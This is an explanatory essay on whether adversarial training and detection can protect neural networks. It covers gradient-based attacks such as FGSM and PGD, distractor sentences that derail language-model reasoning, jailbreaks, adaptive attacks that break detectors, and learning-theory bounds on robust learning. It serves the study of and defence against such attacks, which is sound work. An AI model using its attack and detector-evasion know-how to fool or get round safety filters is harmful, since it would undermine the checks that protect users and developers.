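# Can adversarial training fully protect a neural network, and what does detection add?

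## Adversarial inputs, detectors and three meanings of full protection

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. Developers attack the network while they train it, collect altered inputs that it handles badly, label them with the correct answers and train on those as well. Detection, the other common defence, uses a separate component or an extra output of the same network to flag suspicious inputs, so that nobody has to rely on the network's answers to them. Researchers developed most of the theory of both defences on image classifiers, from 2013 onwards, and the same questions now arise for language models. Critics of adversarial training object that no finite set of examples can cover every input an attacker might send. The strength of that objection depends on what "full protection" means, and the phrase has at least three distinct meanings.

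### Networks and the inputs that fool them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. An image classifier, for example, is a function f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k} that takes m pixel values and returns one of k labels. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a finite set of labelled examples. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For any other image, the label is whatever the fitted function returns. Machine learning is useful because that label is usually right for new images of the same kind.

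An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The best-known case starts with a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labels correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although a person sees no difference.

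They found the change with what they called the fast gradient sign method. It works out, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss. Training does the same calculation for the parameters; here the attacker does it for the input. Every pixel then moves by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for its success is simple addition. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size a. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its own weight, the sum changes by ε·a·n. No single pixel changes visibly, but the total grows with the number of pixels. Random noise is much less harmful because its pushes mostly cancel.

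Language models have a similar weakness. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek V3 a textbook question about the probability of getting at least ten heads in twelve fair coin flips, given that the first two are heads. The answer is 7/128, since 56 of the 1,024 possible outcomes for the other ten flips have eight or more heads. When they added the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, the model changed its answer from 7/128 to 7/32.

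Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in their results it left the error rate of the stronger model, DeepSeek R1, unchanged. When they tried three different additions and counted a problem as wrong if any of them led to a wrong answer, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. Hints tailored to each problem can lower accuracy more. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained a small model to write derivations that start with a valid step and then introduce a fallacy. With one such hint attached to each problem, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.6% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Developers worry most about a kind of adversarial example called a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a language model produce output they trained it to refuse.

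### How the two defences began

Attackers had long been evading simpler classifiers. By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their emails to get past filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that deep networks fail on changes too small to see, and reported it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated the attack as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change r for which f(x + r) equals a chosen wrong label, while every pixel stays within its legal range. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. One figure shows slightly altered pictures that the classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich". Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different data, though much less often.

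On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A deliberate search therefore easily found failures that are hard to hit by chance.

The same paper contains the first proposal to train on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues kept a continually refreshed pool of them and mixed it into the training data of a small digit classifier. Test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of that size with a standard form of regularisation. That figure measures accuracy on ordinary digits, not resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues measured resistance. Their method was fast enough to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, and the error rate on attacked digits dropped from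 89.4% to 17.9%. Later work recast the procedure as a min-max problem. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that a network with enough units can represent a function that resists small changes to its input. Ordinary training does nothing to favour such a function, so the training procedure has to be designed to encourage it.

Their paper also includes ideas about detection. One was an old idea, an extra output for a "rubbish class" of inputs that belong to no category. Another was to monitor the model's confidence. Radial basis function networks, an older design that responds strongly only near particular points, got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but their average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A confidence threshold could have caught most of those errors. However, these networks generalise poorly, and the adversarially trained network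 was still 81.4% confident, on average, when an attack fooled it. Researchers later built dedicated detectors, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reported in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that subsequent attacks had broken many of them.

### What the attacker may do

Any claim about a defence needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. The usual advice, borrowed from cryptography, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.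 A threat model also limits what counts as a break. If a defence is claimed to be safe against changes up to a certain size, a larger change that succeeds does not disprove the claim, though it may show that the claim is of little use. Success rates measured under different threat models are therefore not comparable, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

The part of the threat model that does most of the work in the theory is the perturbation set S(x), the set of altered versions of an input x that the attacker may submit. For images it is often a ball of radius ε,

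S(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}

where d is some measure of distance. If d is the largest change to any single pixel, the altered panda lies in a ball of radius 0.007. For text, S(x) might contain every version of a question with one word replaced, the kind of attack studied in *MSCR* (2025), or every version with an irrelevant sentence at the end.

A ball is mathematically convenient but describes most real attackers poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it counts as a large change under the usual distances. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of freedoms an attacker might have, from making only changes that no human could notice to submitting any input. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop and reframe the picture as long as viewers still enjoy the fight. A spammer has no starting image and writes the message from scratch. Gilmer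 and colleagues looked for a real system in which the attacker's changes must be unnoticeable, but could not find a compelling example.

With S(x) in hand, the standard measure of failure is easy to state. The ordinary risk of a classifier is its error rate on ordinary inputs, P[f(x) ≠ y]. Its robust risk is the share of ordinary inputs for which some allowed alteration makes it err:

Rε(f) = P[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in S(x)]

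Suppose a classifier gets 3 photographs in 100 wrong, and another 40 have at least one altered version that it gets wrong. Its risk is 3% and its robust risk is 43%. In practice, nobody can search all of S(x) for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the failures it finds. This count is a lower bound on the robust risk, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is.

### Detectors, abstention and adaptive attacks

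A detector flags or rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) treats the classifier and its detector as one function that can also output ⊥, meaning that it abstains. The system succeeds on an unaltered input x if it labels x correctly and returns either the correct label or ⊥ on every x′ in S(x). The robust risk with detection is the share of ordinary inputs on which it fails either condition. Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would have zero robust risk. Real detectors do reject some harmless inputs, and the share of harmless inputs they wrongly flag is the false-positive rate. For language models, the detector is often a prompt filter, which screens a prompt before the model answers it.

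Detectors are especially easy to overrate because their results depend so much on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker settles on a method first, the defender can collect samples of its output and learn to recognise them. A more meaningful test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same rule, holding that a study of one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

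### Three things "fully protect" can mean

1. (Total correctness) The model is right on every possible input.
2. (Robustness around ordinary inputs) The model is right on every allowed alteration of nearly all ordinary inputs.
3. (Security within a budget) No attacker with a stated budget finds a failure.

Total correctness is the most natural reading of "full protection" and the hardest to make sense of, because many inputs have no right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random static to an ordinary digit classifier, and in 98.35% of cases it gave some digit a probability above one half. Since the sensible response to static is to abstain, a more reasonable standard would let the model decline to answer but require that it never be confidently wrong about an input whose answer is clear.

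*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image that human judges unanimously see as a bird or unanimously see as a bicycle. The defending model answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and a single confident mistake breaks it. To prevent constant abstention, the model must also correctly label 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The main prize goes to the first defence that survives 90 days of attacks. Survival is evidence that nobody found a mistake in that time, but it does not establish that none exists.

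Robustness around ordinary inputs requires a robust risk below some small number δ. An input counts as vulnerable if any alteration in S(x) succeeds, but a fraction δ of ordinary inputs may remain vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues stress that robust risk is an average over the data and "not a worst case guarantee". How much this matters depends on who picks the starting input. If δ is 1%, an attacker who has to work with whatever photograph comes along fails about 99 times in 100, but an attacker who can choose the photograph needs only one from the vulnerable 1%.

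This kind of robustness is hard to define for language models. An image classifier errs when its label differs from the true one, but a language model's reply has no such simple test. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asks what mathematical function would equal 1 exactly when a reply contains forbidden instructions, and he has no answer. There is also no obvious way to define which prompts count as close to a given one.

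Security within a budget allows failures to exist if they are too hard to find. Encryption works this way, since someone who tried every key would eventually find the right one, but the search would take too long to be practical. The budget must be explicit and can cover the attacker's queries, computing power and knowledge. Rajeev and colleagues allowed their automated attacker up to 20 rounds of revision per problem and changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 574 of 1,618 problems that it had solved, though judging by a later manual check, some of the revised questions had probably changed meaning too. The count could well differ with a different number of rounds.

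Ordinary testing is a poor guide to robustness within such a budget. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker can use the gradient to search for the failure. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Short of a proof, the only evidence is that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed.

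A single wrong answer on any input refutes total correctness, but it need not affect the other two kinds of protection. A digit classifier that labels a patch of static "5" is not correct on every input, but the static may lie far outside S(x) for every digit that anyone would write, which would leave the robust risk unchanged. Even a failure inside S(x) may affect only a few ordinary inputs, or take more queries to find than the attacker has. The observation that finite training data leaves most of the input space unvisited therefore bears directly only on total correctness. To refute robustness around ordinary inputs, a critic must also show that errors lie within the allowed distance of a substantial share of those inputs. To refute security within a budget, the critic must show that an attacker can find such an error within that budget. Both were true of the undefended networks of 2013,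 where a modest search found an error close to every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. Whether they remain true after adversarial training depends on how the training changes the function between and around its examples.

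## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that an attack can find in a region around each training image, while ordinary training lowers the loss only at the images themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its now-standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

### The min-max objective

For n training examples, the objective is

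min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max { J(θ, x′, yᵢ) : x′ in S(xᵢ) }

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst altered version of image xᵢ that the threat model allows. The outer minimum is the lowest average of these losses that any setting of the network's parameters θ can give. Mądry and colleagues define the average over the whole distribution of images, but in practice developers have only the training set to average over.

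This objective is useful because a low enough value guarantees that the network resists every alteration it covers. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If that loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half and the network's answer is right. So if the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, no alteration in S(x) fools the network, however the attacker searches for one. The objective does not constrain the network's answers on inputs outside every S(xᵢ).

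### One training step

For most deep networks nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers search for a high value instead. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient ascent, which the literature usually calls PGD, for projected gradient descent, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

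where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left S(x) back to the nearest point inside. Their recipe for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, works like this for a picture of a ship:

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to each of the picture's 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 255.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each value, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
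3. Reset any value that is now more than 8 from the original to exactly 8 away.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Adjust the weights once, by ordinary gradient descent, to lower the loss on the resulting picture with the label "ship".

When training returns to the same image of a ship, the weights have changed and the attack starts from a new random point, so the network trains on a different version of it. There is therefore no fixed set of adversarial examples for the network to memorise.

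The weight update treats the attacked picture as fixed, although new weights may make a different picture the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the true maximum gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions fail here, since their networks have kinks and the search finds only approximate maxima. They support the procedure with experiments in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

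### A linear classifier, where the worst case is exact

For a linear classifier the inner maximum needs no search at all. Take one that computes a score w·x + b from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, now scaled to run from 0 to 1, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker may change each value by up to ε = 8/255, about 0.031. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each value contributes to the score independently, so no other choice does better. The score moves by

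ε · Σ|wⱼ| = 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

Random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 0.02.

Call y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. An image with a margin of 1.5 keeps at least 0.54 under any allowed attack, so the classifier is correct everywhere in the box around it. An image with a margin of 0.5 can end up at −0.46, and the attacker wins. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the corresponding worst-case loss for logistic regression, the standard way of training such a classifier:

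log(1 + exp(ε · Σ|wⱼ| − y(w·x + b)))

Minimising this for a single image constrains every point in its box. Each value has up to 17 allowed settings in an 8-bit file, so the box contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures that such a file can store, and infinitely many points between them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, argue that adversarial training is a form of data augmentation and so "cannot possibly hope to cover an infinite space". That conclusion doesn't follow for a linear classifier, because the loss at one corner of the box bounds the loss at every other point.

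The formula also implies that adversarial training can either raise the margin or shrink Σ|wⱼ|, and that the pressure to shrink fades once the margin is large enough. Without that pressure, the error rate under the worst-case change can be very high. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they applied the exact worst-case change with ε = 0.25.

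### Why deep networks lose the exactness

A linear classifier's score has the same gradient everywhere, so a single calculation is enough to find the worst corner of the box. Most image networks are linear only within separate regions of the input space. The gradient changes from one region to the next, so a direction that raises the loss at the original photograph may lower it slightly farther away. A search that moves only toward higher loss can therefore stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one elsewhere in the box.

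Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence for this conjecture is reasonably good, though they concede that isolated higher peaks could exist.

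For very small networks, formal verification can check whether an attack has missed any successful alterations. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, adversarially trained a small digit classifier and attacked it at ε = 0.1, using 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The classifier got 97.66% of the digits right under attack. Exact verification put the figure at 96.7%, so this fairly thorough search had missed a successful alteration for about one digit in a hundred. The exact calculation would have taken too long at ε = 0.3, the size they had trained for, or on networks for anything larger than MNIST.

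Adversarial training of a deep network uses a finite number of examples and tries a finite number of attacks on each one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. According to Wong and colleagues, the original recipe of Mądry and colleagues makes 205 passes through the data, so the network trains on about 205 attacked versions of each photograph, out of roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ in the box of allowed changes around it. Whether the network classifies the rest correctly depends on how its function behaves between the points that the attack reached. Correct answers around new photographs also depend on ordinary generalisation, which has its own difficulties. The search for attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises a provable upper bound.

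It matters a lot how those 205 versions are chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on digits with random changes of the full size ε, and it still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong. This was hardly better than an undefended network and far worse than one trained on attacked digits.

### When the inner attack is weak

The inner attack takes up most of the computation, which can be reduced by using a single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). However, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD when ε was large. Wong and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where their network classified 85.18% of ordinary photographs correctly but 0.00% of those attacked with PGD. Starting the single step from a random point in the box, instead of from the photograph, raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%.

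Their explanation is that a full-sized step from the photograph changes each value by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. A further test supports this. When they doubled the step size, which forces the attacked images back to the edge of the box even from a random start, accuracy under PGD fell back to zero.

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it typically happens suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks at ε = 8/255 and tested it on 1,000 held-out images after every pass through the data. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass, while the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training. Pan then repeated the run, saving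 the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per pass. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. A developer who watched only the training loss and ordinary accuracy would have thought the run was going well. Even testing with a three-step attack would have been misleading, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

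In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested such a network with single-step attacks of different sizes. A network trained at 8/255 did well against changes of 6/255 but badly against changes of 2/255. The loss surface had bent so that the loss was low where the training attack landed but high between that point and the clean image. After a collapse, accuracy on attacked images can even exceed accuracy on clean ones, which should make any evaluator suspicious.

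Further training does not repair the damage because the training loss has almost no slope for gradient descent to follow back to robust weights. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust through the collapse, and measured the loss along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan's remedy is to test with ten-step PGD after each pass through the training data and reset the weights to their average if accuracy drops more than eight points below its best. With a more elaborate single-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its runs, none of four runs using this remedy collapsed. The remedy does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts too. This kind of monitoring can also miss a collapse, as in another run where accuracy under PGD stayed high on the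 held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared.

An inner attack that takes little computation can still work. Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training with a random start is as effective as training with PGD, though their own table shows a small gap. With the same accelerated training techniques, the best single-step version reached 46.06% accuracy under attack and seven-step PGD training reached 50.69%, a modest loss for a large reduction in computation. The strength of the inner attack can also be decisive for language models. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a 2026 preprint on the resources needed to reach safety targets, training spam classifiers against random-token attacks did not bring the success rate of a stronger, gradient-guided attack below the 10% target at any model size.

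### What it costs

An attack of N steps needs N gradient calculations for each batch, and the weight update needs one more. Seven-step training should therefore take about eight times as long as ordinary training, and single-step training about twice as long. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports times for both kinds on the same network and data. On CIFAR-10, multi-step PGD training took 6,954 seconds and plain single-step FGSM training took 1,996. If FGSM training takes about twice as long as ordinary training, PGD training takes about seven times as long. The better single-step methods tested came within one percentage point of the most robust PGD variant in less than half the time.

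On larger problems, developers tend to use weaker attacks to save computation. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the experiments in *Generalist++* (2025) used three PGD steps instead of ten. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, updated only about 5% of a pretrained network's weights and roughly matched the robustness of full adversarial training. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of calculations. More computation would not necessarily solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, even with unlimited data.

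Adversarial training also needs larger networks, because the boundary between classes has to avoid whole boxes around the training images, not just single points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training worked on the same networks.

Even large networks lose accuracy on ordinary inputs when they are trained adversarially. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of ordinary photographs correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with standard models of the same or a similar design. Models trained to resist attacks that limit the change to each pixel lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and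 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the 186 comparisons use a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the other two barely change. Some robust models also had extra training data, so adversarial training alone may reduce accuracy more than these averages suggest.

The linear classifier suggests one reason for the loss. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values is, on average, 0.01 above its midpoint in one class and 0.01 below it in the other. With weights of 0.01, these small differences together add about 0.31 to the average margin, which helps on ordinary images. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can subtract 0.96 through the same weights. A classifier trained for the worst case therefore does better to ignore these differences, which leaves it with less information for classifying ordinary images.

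## The argument that finite training cannot cover the input space

Adversarial training exposes a network to only a tiny part of the inputs it could receive, however long the training lasts. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) turned this into a general objection in *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks*. They treat the input space of a deep network as infinite because the data have so many dimensions, and they infer that there could be infinitely many "blind spots", their informal name for adversarial examples. They classify adversarial training as data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. No finite set of copies can cover an infinite space, so developers would have to retrain the network each time somebody found a new adversarial example.

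Other researchers have put the point more mildly. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth object that adversarial training needs "an unreasonable quantity of training data" because of the dimension of images, and they built a detector instead. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) makes a similar remark about enumerating inputs and reports measurements of blind spots in trained networks.

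Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The input space is infinite, or at least too large to enumerate.
2. The inputs on which a network fails could be just as numerous.
3. Adversarial training uses a finite number of examples.
4. A network is right only on inputs it has trained on, or on inputs close to them.

Wang and colleagues argue for the first three. They come close to stating the fourth when they write that a retrained network would "only be robust with respect to previously observed adversarial samples", though they make an exception for some inputs near the training data. The conclusion depends on the fourth, because without it a network could be right on any number of inputs it never saw. They also grant that adversarial training works against powerful, easy-to-execute attacks, which is a large concession if those are the attacks a developer worries about.

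### How large the input spaces are

A pixel in an ordinary greyscale image has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images in MNIST's 28×28-pixel format. For CIFAR-10, it is more relevant to count the boxes of half-width 8/255 needed to fill the space of images. Each box spans 16/255 of the range of each colour value, so it takes 16 boxes to cover one value and 16³⁰⁷² to cover all 3,072. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a realistic vocabulary size is 100,000 tokens.

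| Inputs | Calculation | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28 greyscale images | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| 32×32 colour images | 256³⁰⁷² | 10⁷³⁹⁸ |
| Boxes of half-width 8/255 that cover the CIFAR-10 space | 16³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁹ |
| Prompts of 1,000 tokens | 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ |

Perfect training on the box around every training photograph in CIFAR-10 would cover only 50,000 of the roughly 10³⁶⁹⁹ boxes needed to fill the input space. Larger boxes do not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits. At that size, two boxes span the range of each pixel, but covering the whole space still takes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

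All of these numbers are finite, because digital inputs of bounded length always form a finite set. The space becomes infinite only if pixel values can be any real number or prompts can have any length. Wang and colleagues cite Goodfellow and colleagues for the infinite input space, although Goodfellow and colleagues note that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel. The distinction matters for arguments from undecidability, which require unbounded inputs, but it matters little here because the first premise requires only that there be too many inputs to enumerate, and nobody can train on 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images.

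The problem is also somewhat smaller than the counts suggest, because nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images are random noise and have no correct label, so a network cannot misclassify them.

### The same reasoning would rule out ordinary learning

CIFAR-10 provides a test of the fourth premise. Photographs of two different ships differ by more than 8/255 in many of their colour values, so a new photograph almost never lies in the box around a training photograph. If networks were right only inside those boxes, they would have to guess on new photographs. Yet the undefended network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of them correctly. A defender of the argument could define "close" more loosely, but would then have to show that attacked photographs are not close to the training data under that definition.

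A one-dimensional case shows how a learner can classify most of infinitely many inputs correctly after seeing only finitely many. Suppose inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is + above some unknown threshold t and − below it. A learner sees n labelled examples and puts its threshold at the smallest one labelled +. It is then wrong only on numbers between t and that example. For this gap to be wider than 0.01, all n examples must have missed the stretch of length 0.01 just above t, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ. With 500 examples, that probability is about 0.7%, so the learner almost always gets at least 99% of the numbers right.

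Now suppose an attacker can shift any input by up to r, and that no ordinary input lies within r of t, since otherwise even the true threshold would fail. The learner can put its threshold r below the smallest + example, so that it correctly labels every allowed shift of every training example. An ordinary input is then vulnerable only if it lies between t + r and that example. By the same calculation, 500 examples almost always bring the robust risk below 1%. For every other ordinary input, the learner correctly labels all of the infinitely many altered versions, and it needs no extra examples to do so.

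This works because a single threshold separates the labels and the learner uses only thresholds. The coverage argument would be correct for a learner that stored its examples in a lookup table and guessed everywhere else. Whether finite training is enough therefore depends on how the learned function behaves between its training examples.

However, the threshold learner still mislabels a narrow range of inputs. In the version without shifts, its threshold is typically about 0.002 too high. Random inputs rarely fall into that gap, but an attacker who can submit any number can find the learned threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. After a dozen queries, the highest number that the learner labelled − is usually mislabelled.

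Deep networks lie somewhere between a threshold, where one adjustment can correct many inputs, and a lookup table, where each input must be corrected separately. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a digit classifier's outputs along the direction of an attack and found wrong answers in long unbroken stretches rather than at isolated points. Such a region contains infinitely many adversarial examples, but one change to the weights can correct many of them together. That would help explain why adversarial training on MNIST also protected digits that were not in the training set. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples built on the original, undefended network, which misclassified most of them.

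Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to stop classifying random static as digits, with no loss of accuracy on real digits. No two samples of static are alike, so the network must have generalised beyond its training samples. But they could still fool it by applying one step of the fast gradient sign method to a sample of static.

### Robust learning from a finite sample

The threshold example is a special case of a theorem in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019). The theorem applies to classes of predictors with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of flexibility. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them + or −, some predictor in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension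 1, because they can give a single number either label but cannot label the smaller of two numbers + and the larger −. Linear classifiers of 28×28 images have VC dimension 785, one more than the number of pixels.

A class with a small VC dimension cannot fit arbitrary labels on many inputs, so a predictor from it that fits a large sample is probably right elsewhere. If some predictor in the class is perfect, then about

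(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough, up to a constant factor, to reach an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension. This holds for every distribution of inputs.

Montasser and colleagues proved that every class with a finite VC dimension d is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation set S(x). If some predictor in the class has zero robust risk, a finite sample is enough to bring the learner's robust risk below any chosen ε with high probability. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with d, but it does not depend on how many altered versions each input has, even if S(x) is infinite.

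Their proof replaces the infinitely many altered inputs with a finite list:

1. Take many small subsets of the training set. For each, find a predictor in the class that is right on every allowed alteration of every example in the subset.
2. Collect all allowed alterations of all training examples, and group them by which of these predictors get them right. Ten predictors, for example, allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups.
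3. Keep one altered input from each group. Use boosting, a method that concentrates on the cases earlier predictors got wrong, to assemble a majority vote that is right on all of them.
4. The vote must then be right on every other member of each group, because the predictors treat the whole group alike.

The final vote depends on only a limited number of the training examples, so a standard theorem bounds its robust risk on new inputs.

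A majority vote usually lies outside the original class. For example, most votes among linear classifiers are not linear. Learning theorists call a learner "proper" if it must return a member of the class and "improper" if it may return something else. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. Their construction can be illustrated with 300 photographs whose correct label is +. Each predictor in the class labels everything + except for one altered image near each of 100 photographs, and no two predictors mislabel the same image. Suppose that only 200 of the photographs ever occur, that one predictor's errors are all near the other 100, and that the learner sees 100 examples. It can avoid predictors with errors near the photographs it has seen, but it cannot tell which of the unseen photographs occur. For some choice of the 200, the predictor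 it picks will on average leave at least a quarter of ordinary inputs vulnerable. By combining such classes of every size, they obtained a class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

These flaws are the kind of isolated blind spot that the coverage argument depends on, and a learner that must pick one predictor from this class cannot avoid them. But no two predictors share a flaw, so a majority vote of any three is right on every alteration of all 300 photographs.

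Two papers have since removed the exponential growth. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains predictors robustly on many random resamples of the training set and takes their majority vote, a technique known as bagging. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, instead form each resample by keeping each example with probability one half. In their short proof, they suppose that a vote trained without a certain example fails on some alteration of it. At least half of the predictors in that vote are then wrong on the alteration, but every predictor that trained on the example is right. A predictor's mistakes therefore reveal which examples it did not train on. Because a class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of patterns of mistakes, Hanneke and Shaeiri can prove that there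 are at most 60d such examples, however large the training set.

With m examples, the expected robust risk is therefore at most about 60d/m. For linear classifiers of 28×28 images, this bound falls to 1% at about 4.7 million examples, far fewer than 10¹⁸⁸⁸, provided that some linear classifier stays correct under every allowed change. In the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs the same number of examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. For particular distributions, it can still need many more.

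### What the theorems leave out

The theorems apply to deep networks in principle. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a network of fixed design, built from the most common type of unit, has a finite VC dimension. It grows roughly as W·L·log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. For 10 million weights and 20 layers, that is about 4.7 billion, before any constant factor. With the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, the bound on the robust risk is far above 100%, so it gives a developer no guarantee.

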